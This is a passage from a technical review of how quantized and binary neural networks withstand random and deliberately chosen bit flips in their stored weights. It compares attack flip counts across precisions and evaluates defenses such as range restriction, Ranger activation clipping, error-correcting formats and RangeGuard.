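| 4 | 1.328 pR² | 0.332 R² | 1.735 pR² |
| 2 | 1.250 pR² | 0.625 R² | 5.000 pR² |

If every stored bit has the same chance of flipping, int4 and int8 weights suffer almost the same squared error, or 28% more in int4 with the common scale. If a fixed number of bits flip, each flip causes on average about twice as much squared error in int4 as in int8, or 2.6 times as much with the common scale.

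Flipping one of the top four bits of an int8 code changes it by 128, 64, 32 or 16 steps, which are nearly the same real amounts as the 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps of an int4 code. The lower four int8 bits contribute only 0.4% of the expected squared error from flips. Moving from int8 to int4 therefore removes only the bits that were almost harmless, and the four harmful bits remain.

The weight of 0.01 from the earlier example rounds to the code 0 in int4, with a scale of 0.5/7. These are its four possible flips:

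| Bit | New code | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | −8 | −0.571 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.143 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.071 |

The worst int4 flip is slightly worse than the worst int8 flip, which changes the same weight to −0.492. The mildest int4 flip changes the weight 18 times as much as the mildest int8 flip.

The range R matters far more than the number of bits. With block scales, a block whose largest weight is 0.05 has a tenth of the range of the whole example tensor, so its expected squared error is a hundredth as large. A 4-bit model with block scales can therefore be more robust than an int8 model with one scale per tensor, but an int8 model would gain as much from the same block scales.

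Developers can also shrink R by choosing a scale that clips the largest weights. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) sets the scale of its 3-bit weights by the 99th percentile of the weights' magnitudes instead of the maximum. It reports that a top-bit flip then changes a weight by two to four times less.

In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) conclude that using fewer bits does not necessarily make a network more tolerant of errors. They trained image classifiers with binary, 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit weights and flipped weight bits at random. They explain tolerance by the margin, the gap between a network's highest and second-highest class scores. A wrong weight changes the answer only if it closes this gap. Training for a wider margin raised the accuracy of a 4-bit clothing classifier by 15.32% over standard training when 1% of the bits flipped, so networks in the same format can differ widely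 in tolerance.

### Chosen flips at 8, 6 and 4 bits

Attackers mostly choose top bits, and a top-bit flip moves a weight by about R at any precision, a change *SANAI* (2026) describes as half the weight's range. Ghavami and colleagues give the same explanation for why 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions of a MobileNetV2 all fell below 10% accuracy when the attacker knew at least 80% of the weights.

Three studies used the gradient search on image classifiers at several precisions. Rakin and colleagues, who introduced the search in 2019, attacked each network five times. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) averaged the flip counts of the successful attacks among 100 attempts, and *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported the best of three. The table gives the number of flips needed to reach roughly chance accuracy, with medians for the 2019 study.

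| Study | Network and dataset | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Velčický and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 19 | not tested | 15 |
| Velčický and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 106 | not tested | 80 |
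| Velčický and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 104 | not tested | 171 |
| Velčický and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 428 | not tested | 499 |
| Rakin, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | not tested | 25 |
| Rakin, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 17 | not tested | 30 |
| Rakin, Yang and colleagues | VGG, CIFAR-10 | 34 | not tested | 26 |

The 4-bit version needed more flips in seven of the 11 rows and fewer in four. None of these differences is larger than the fourfold variation that Hector and colleagues found by changing only the training seed of an 8-bit ResNet-20. Individual attacks also vary widely, taking between 11 and 614 flips on the 4-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Rakin and colleagues saw no obvious relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips, and later results give little reason to revise that conclusion.

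Velčický and colleagues also recorded which bits three kinds of attack flipped. The top bit accounted for 80% of the flips in 8-bit networks and 71% in 4-bit networks.

Extra bits make an attack harder if they add redundancy instead of precision. DeepNcode, a defense by Velčický and colleagues, stores each 4-bit weight as a 7-bit codeword. Any two valid codewords differ in at least three bits, and two weights that used to differ only in the top bit now differ in all seven. An attacker needs about 6.6 times as many flips on average to make the same changes, and the weights take 75% more memory. Storing 8-bit weights as 12-bit codewords requires about 11.3 times as many flips and takes 50% more memory.

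### One electromagnetic pulse, four formats

The electromagnetic experiment by Breier and colleagues is the most direct physical comparison of int8 and int4. They divided the weights of four ImageNet classifiers into 4 MB chunks, loaded one chunk at a time into a memory chip and fired a single pulse at the chip. They put the damaged chunk back into the network and measured the network's accuracy on 4,096 images. This produced 352 damaged models.

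The table shows top-1 accuracy after a pulse hit a chunk from the beginning, middle or end of the network.

| Network and format | No pulse | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, int8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet34, int8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet50, int8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet50, int4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, float32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
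| VGG-11, float16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, int8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, int4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

Breier and colleagues left out the other combinations, including the int4 versions of ResNet18 and ResNet34, because every pulse had reduced accuracy too far for a useful comparison. A final float16 chunk of only 1.4 MB was an exception to the floating-point collapse. No format protected the first layers. The researchers conclude that int8 offers the best balance of accuracy and resistance.

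That conclusion depends partly on the kind of fault. The pulses often set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110, which ruins floating-point weights. In int8, these bytes represent −1 and −2. At the example scale of 0.5/127, the weights become −0.004 and −0.008, so the fault has nearly the same effect as setting the weight to zero.

In int4, each byte holds two weights, and 11111111 sets both to −1, which is −0.071 at the example scale of 0.5/7. The byte 11111110 gives −0.071 and −0.143. These errors are much larger than in int8, and they cancel less than random errors do because they all move weights toward the same negative values.

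A different fault could reverse the order. If a pulse set bytes to 10000000, every affected int8 weight would become −128 steps, the most extreme value. In int4, half the affected weights would become −8, which is just as extreme, and the other half would become 0. Some of the observed faults were also harsher on int8. Breier and colleagues print the contents of memory after a pulse, which include runs where every second byte is 00111100. That is 60 in int8, nearly half the largest weight.

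Chunk size also affects the comparison. A 4 MB chunk holds about one million weights in float32, two million in float16, four million in int8 and eight million in int4, so each pulse exposed a larger share of the network in the smaller formats. The float32 networks collapsed even though each pulse reached the fewest weights, which makes the result for floating point more convincing.

The comparison between int8 and int4 is unfair to int4 because the last chunk holds more weights in that format. VGG-11 has about 133 million weights, and the last chunk contains whatever remains after the full ones, which works out to about 2.8 million weights in int8 and 7 million in int4. The final layer has 4.1 million weights. If the chunks follow the order of the layers, the int8 pulse hit only part of that layer, while the int4 chunk also included weights from the layer before. The gap between 54% and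 20% accuracy therefore does not measure the effect of format alone.

ResNet50 provides a fairer test because the last chunk should contain about 400,000 of its 25.6 million weights in both formats. Accuracy was 49% in int8 and 22% in int4. This is one result from one type of fault, but it matches the prediction based on the byte patterns.

The chunk size may also explain why VGG-11 survived hits in the middle. One of its layers contains about 77% of its weights, so a chunk inside that layer covers about 4% of it in int8 and 8% in int4.

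### Binary networks as a defense

A binary weight has only one bit, so an attacker can't choose a more significant one to flip. The flip changes the weight by twice its magnitude. All the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, so every flip in that layer changes a weight by the same amount.

Suppose the largest int8 weight in a layer is five times the layer's typical (root-mean-square) weight. Flipping an int8 weight's top bit then causes a squared error of about 25 times the mean square of the weights, compared with 4 times for flipping a binary weight. Binary weights therefore have a clear advantage against chosen flips. A random int8 flip causes an average squared error of about 4.2 times the mean square, almost the same as a binary flip, so most of the binary network's advantage against random flips comes from having one bit per weight instead of eight.

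A fully binary network rounds both its weights and its activations to −1 or 1. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. Yayla and Kumar explain that one flip changes this count by 1, so the output stays the same unless the count crosses the threshold.

Rakin, Yang and colleagues compared these designs using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the gradient search as the attack:

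| ResNet-20 version | Accuracy without flips | Flips to reach about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7% | 28 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| Binary weights and activations | 82.33% | 1,080 |

Binary weights alone roughly tripled the number of flips needed. Binarizing the activations as well multiplied that number by another 12, so most of the resistance comes from the activations. This fits Bacellar and colleagues' analysis of activation functions, in which a function with only two outputs masks any error too small to change the output. The fully binary network also lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on a task with only ten classes.

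To recover the lost accuracy, the RA-BNN method lets the network add channels early in training and then fixes its size and trains it further. The researchers tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet and stopped each attack at 5,000 flips:

| ResNet-18 version | Accuracy without flips | Accuracy after the attack | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 69.1% | 0.11% | 13 |
| Binary | 51.9% | 4.33% | 5,000 |
| Binary with added channels | 60.9% | 37.1% | 5,000 |

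Before any flips, the larger binary network was still 8 percentage points less accurate than the 8-bit one. It needs about 73 million weight bits, which is only about a fifth less memory than the 8-bit network's roughly 94 million. The plain binary network needs 11.7 million.

Adding channels can make a binary network less resistant to flips. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, an attack that tried to force every image into one chosen class needed 529 flips against the plain binary network and 226 against the one with added channels. Both counts are far above the six flips that broke the 8-bit version.

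Rakin, Yang and colleagues consider 5,000 flips impractical. They estimate that flipping that many bits would take seven months, based on an earlier attack that took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits. But the practical limit depends on the machine. Velčický and colleagues cite another attack that flipped 0.31 bits per second. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about four and a half hours.

The attacks in these tests also flipped only weight bits. A binary network must still store a multi-bit threshold or bias for each neuron, and an attacker who targets those values might need far fewer than 1,080 flips.

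Evidence from random faults also favors binary networks, though not on every measure. Breier and colleagues cite a radiation test of digit classifiers on a programmable chip. The binary network produced 39% fewer wrong outputs than the float32 one, but about 12% more of its errors changed the predicted digit.

### Replacing weights with truth tables

Bacellar and colleagues remove the weights altogether. Each neuron in their networks reads a few binary inputs, uses them as an address and outputs the bit stored there. A neuron with six inputs stores 64 bits, and flipping one of them changes the output for only one of the 64 input patterns, whereas flipping a binary weight affects the sum for every input.

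On the same four small tasks, flipping 10% of the stored bits lowered these networks' accuracy by about 2%, and flipping 20% lowered it by 8%. Standard floating-point convolutional networks for these tasks had fallen to chance accuracy by a 1% flip rate, and their binary versions failed at a slightly higher rate. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such tables can replace a large convolutional network or a language model.

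## Can limits on the range of values stop the damage?

An int8 flip can do only limited harm because the format cannot represent huge numbers. Software can impose a similar limit on a floating-point network by cutting off values outside the range seen in normal operation, a technique called range restriction. Clamping the stored weights removes a huge error before the network multiplies by it, and clipping the activations keeps a huge output from reaching the next layer. Both remove most of the damage from exponent flips with little overhead, but neither can detect a wrong value within the normal range.

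### Clamping the weights

The largest weight in the example tensor is 0.5, so a clamp limits every weight to between −0.5 and 0.5. A top-exponent flip changes the weight of 0.01 to 3.4 × 10^36, and the clamp reduces that to 0.5. With an input of 0.5, the neuron's sum is then off by 0.245, about the same as the 0.25 error from the worst int8 flip in that weight.

Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, tested a different repair on float32 networks. The software stores the model's smallest and largest parameters and resets the top exponent bit to 0 in any parameter it finds outside that range. This exactly reverses the most harmful flip, which changes that bit from 0 to 1, so 3.4 × 10^36 becomes 0.01 again. In a MobileNet that detects people in photographs, only 13 of 221,794 parameters had a top exponent bit of 1 before any flip. If a flip pushes one of those 13 out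 of range, the reset shrinks it almost to zero, effectively deleting it.

The table compares the two repairs, with the range set to ±0.5.

| Weight | Flipped bit | No check | Clamp | Top-bit reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10^36 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | exponent bit 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | exponent bit 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

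The reset does not correct the weight of 0.3, because its top exponent bit is still 0 after the flip. This matters less if the range covers the whole model and extends past ±2, because only a flip of the top exponent bit can move a weight between −2 and 2 outside that range.

Abumandour flipped each bit in up to 100,000 parameters of each of six networks and counted the parameters in which at least one flip caused a relative accuracy drop of 10%.

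| Network | Vulnerable without the check | Vulnerable with the check |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEncoder | 64.99% | 0.59% |
| DS-CNN | 51.95% | 7.94% |
| ResNet-8 | 48.74% | 2.81% |
| DenseNet121 | 32.40% | 0.09% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.00% | 0.11% |
| MobileNetV1 | 9.60% | 0.44% |

The last column counts only flips that leave the parameter in range, assuming the reset repairs all the others. The check slowed the networks by 2.46% on average, and the slowdown grew with model size. Software has to repeat the check whenever it reads the weights, because a bit can flip after the previous check.

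DS-CNN, the smallest network, benefited least. Using a separate range for each tensor lowered its vulnerable share from 7.94% to 6.4% and made little difference to the less vulnerable networks. The ranges are also stored in memory, where their own bits can flip. A flip that makes an upper bound huge disables the check on large positive values. If the check clamps weights to the range, a flip that shrinks the upper bound to almost zero would reduce every positive weight in the tensor to almost zero. Abumandour suggests keeping the ranges in secure memory on the chip.

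The check must also handle NaN, which a flip can produce in normalization weights between 1 and 2. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a test for weights above the maximum or below the minimum misses it. The check can catch NaN by testing whether each weight is inside the range and repairing any that fails.

### Clipping the activations

Without a clamp on the weights, ReLU passes on the neuron's sum of about 1.7 × 10^36 unchanged, while ReLU6 cuts it to 6. With ReLU6, the neuron outputs 6 instead of the correct 1.3, a large error, but one that later layers may absorb.

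Hong and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in two trained ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. They tried ReLU6 and a version of ReLU that caps each layer's activations at the largest value that layer produced on normal images. They counted vulnerable weights the same way as in their other ImageNet tests.

| Network and activation function | Accuracy without flips | Vulnerable weights |
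|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ReLU | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet, ReLU6 | 39.80% | 2.80% |
| AlexNet, capped at observed maximum | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16, ReLU | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16, ReLU6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| VGG16, capped at observed maximum | 64.28% | 12.14% |

ReLU6 reduced AlexNet's share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 3%, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points because the network relies on activations above 6. Capping activations at the observed maximum instead gives almost as much protection without reducing accuracy. Even so, about one in eight of VGG16's weights remained vulnerable. By the same estimate as before, about 180 random flips, instead of about 50, would make at least one harmful flip more likely than not.

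Clipping cannot protect the last layer because its outputs, the class scores, do not pass through ReLU. In AlexNet, that layer holds about 7% of the weights, enough to account for all the weights that were still vulnerable after clipping. In VGG16 it holds only about 3%, so most of the weights that were still vulnerable must be in earlier layers, where a neuron stuck at its maximum can still do harm.

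### Ranger

Ranger, a tool introduced by Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, automates activation clipping. It records the largest value each activation layer produces on 20% of the training data, then clips that layer's activations at that value. It also clips the outputs of some operations that follow, such as pooling, which combines neighboring activations.

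In the Ranger paper's example, one activation layer has a bound of 10 and the next has a bound of 1,000. A fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026, and a convolution spreads that value to many outputs. If Ranger clipped only the activation layers, all those outputs would become 1,000. Pooling cannot produce anything larger than its input, so Ranger also applies the bound of 10 to the pooling step, and the outputs become 10.

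The researchers flipped one random bit in an intermediate result per run. Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of flips that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. In two networks that steer a car, it reduced the share that threw off the steering angle from 23.76% to 2.49%. No network lost accuracy, and in VGG16 only 5 of 50,000 unseen images produced values above the bounds. Ranger added 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations, but average running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

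Tighter bounds offer more protection but reduce accuracy when there are no faults. For one steering network, Chen and colleagues lowered the bounds from the observed maximum to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that caused steering errors of more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, while the average error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. At the 98th percentile, the average error without faults was 4.88 degrees. When they set out-of-range values to zero instead of to the bound, VGG16 gave wrong answers for three of the five images whose normal activations exceeded the bounds.

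These results are weaker evidence about flipped weights than the experiment by Hong and colleagues. Ranger's tests assumed that error correction protected the memory, so no flip hit a stored weight and each error affected only one input. The networks also used fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent and no NaN. In floating point, implementations of minimum and maximum differ in whether they let NaN through, so the same clip may stop NaN in one program and miss it in another.

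### Errors that stay in range

Any range check on weights that is symmetric around zero will miss sign flips, as well as the in-range flips that Guo and colleagues used to break bfloat16 language models.

In-range errors in int8 weights can also be fatal when the weight multiplies an unusually large activation. In the small language model that Liu and Chen studied, a single activation bound for the layer would have to allow values up to 6, the size of the largest activation, so an error 30 times the size of most channels' normal values would fall within it.

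Their rotation method, which spreads the large activation over many channels, avoids this problem. On an NVIDIA H200, it added 5.2% to 14.1% to the time to read a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% to the time to generate each token, more than clipping adds in image classifiers. Rotation also makes a known fatal flip hard to reproduce. A change in one original weight corresponds to small changes in many rotated weights, so an attacker who knows the defense would have to alter thousands of stored bits to recreate the flip.

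### Why clipping does not help int8 networks

Int8 inference already clips each layer's output to a range that developers measured on sample inputs. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger's clips to their six int8 networks and repeated the CoarseHammer attack with the same flips, and its success rate did not change on any network. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were the two ends of the int8 range, so the new clips had no effect. A flip in a high bit of a bias holds its channel's output at one of those ends, so the wrong value is still within the permitted range.

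The researchers then tried stricter limits, with separate bounds for each channel on the output of every operation up to the final scores. This lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs on the other five networks. A pinned channel could no longer exceed its own normal maximum, but it stayed at that maximum for every image and so carried no information about the input.

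These experiments limited the activations but did not check the stored biases. A range check on the biases might work better, because flipping a high bit usually moves a small int32 code far outside its tensor's range. Abumandour tested the remedy described earlier, a majority vote among three copies of each high-precision tensor, and found that it slowed inference by 0.3% on average and added at most 8.2% to a model's size.

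### Protecting the important bits

Error-correcting codes store extra parity bits, computed from the data, that let the hardware identify which bit flipped. They can therefore restore a flipped sign bit, which no range check can detect. Protecting every bit equally takes memory, so Hassan and Rehman built their 16-bit format, UniCASE, around the few bits that matter most.

The format's five parity bits can distinguish 32 cases. Correcting every single flip, every pair of adjacent flips and every run of three in a 16-bit word would require 46, including the case with no error. The format therefore divides its protection unevenly:

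| Bits | Errors the code corrects |
|---|---|
| Sign, the bit that replaces the upper exponent bits, two highest of the four remaining exponent bits, five parity bits | single flips and two or three adjacent flips |
| Two lowest exponent bits, two highest mantissa bits | single flips |
| Three lowest mantissa bits | none |

Without faults, three image classifiers using UniCASE stayed within 0.4 percentage points of their float32 accuracy. Encoding and decoding took up to 30% fewer logic operations than with a code that covers all 46 cases, though the paper does not report running times. When up to one in a million weight bits was randomly corrupted, UniCASE preserved more accuracy than two earlier formats with built-in parity.

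Hassan and Rehman tested only random faults, about 97% of them single flips. The code cannot correct the errors if an attacker flips two non-adjacent bits in the same word. The hardware also converts each word back to float16 or bfloat16 before computing with it, and the code does not protect that copy.

The evidence for language models is thin. The researchers converted five text models without losing accuracy, but did not inject faults into them. Two of the five scored only 43% and 46% on tasks with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing, so their unchanged scores are weak evidence that the format preserves accuracy.

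### Correcting the range instead of the bits

*RangeGuard*, the method by Ko and colleagues, combines error correction with range restriction. Current graphics cards for data centers store 16 parity bits for every 256 bits of data. RangeGuard uses them to protect a short label for each value that records only which range it falls in. In one version for bfloat16, there are four ranges:

| Original magnitude | Replacement if a flip changes the range |
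|---|---|
| below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

When the memory controller reads a block, it recomputes the labels and compares them with the parity bits. If the weight of 0.01 has become 3.4 × 10^36, its label no longer matches the parity bits, and the controller replaces the value with 0.5, as the clamp did in the earlier example. It handles NaN the same way, because the label depends only on the exponent field. The stronger of the two versions can repair two corrupted 32-bit pieces in the same block, even if all 64 of their bits are wrong.

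In tests with realistic patterns of memory faults, an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy sharply once about one bit in 10 billion had flipped. With RangeGuard, the model stayed near its normal accuracy up to one flipped bit in 10 million. RangeGuard slowed general computing programs by an average of 0.008% on a simulated GPU. It needs no extra memory but requires a new memory controller.

It also has the same weakness as range restriction, because sign flips do not change a label, and neither does a flip that turns 0.01 into 0.16. The accuracy tests used only bfloat16 models and random faults. For int8, the design leaves one or two label bits per value, so it could correct an error only very roughly.

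### Ordinary error correction

Conventional error correction treats all bits alike, so it also covers the biases, scales and program code that weight defenses leave out. Ko and colleagues describe the usual scheme on graphics cards, which corrects any single flip in a 256-bit block, detects any two flips, and detects about 99.6% of larger errors.

The overhead of error correction depends on where the hardware stores the parity bits. In one study, physical bit flips ruined float16 classifiers on an NVIDIA graphics card, and turning on error correction slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10%. The card stores parity in a separate region of its ordinary memory, which takes up about 6.5% of the space and requires extra reads. The attack relied on error correction being off, which is the card's default. Newer data-center cards correct errors inside the memory chips by default.

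When a block has two flips, the hardware can detect the error but not repair it, and the job usually has to restart from a saved state. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics cards, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or about once every 18 hours.

Attackers have also caused harmful flips in memory with error correction by flipping several bits in the same protected word. If the scheme on graphics cards catches 99.6% of such errors, most attempts would crash the model instead of silently corrupting it. A crash may be enough for an attacker who only wants to take a service offline.
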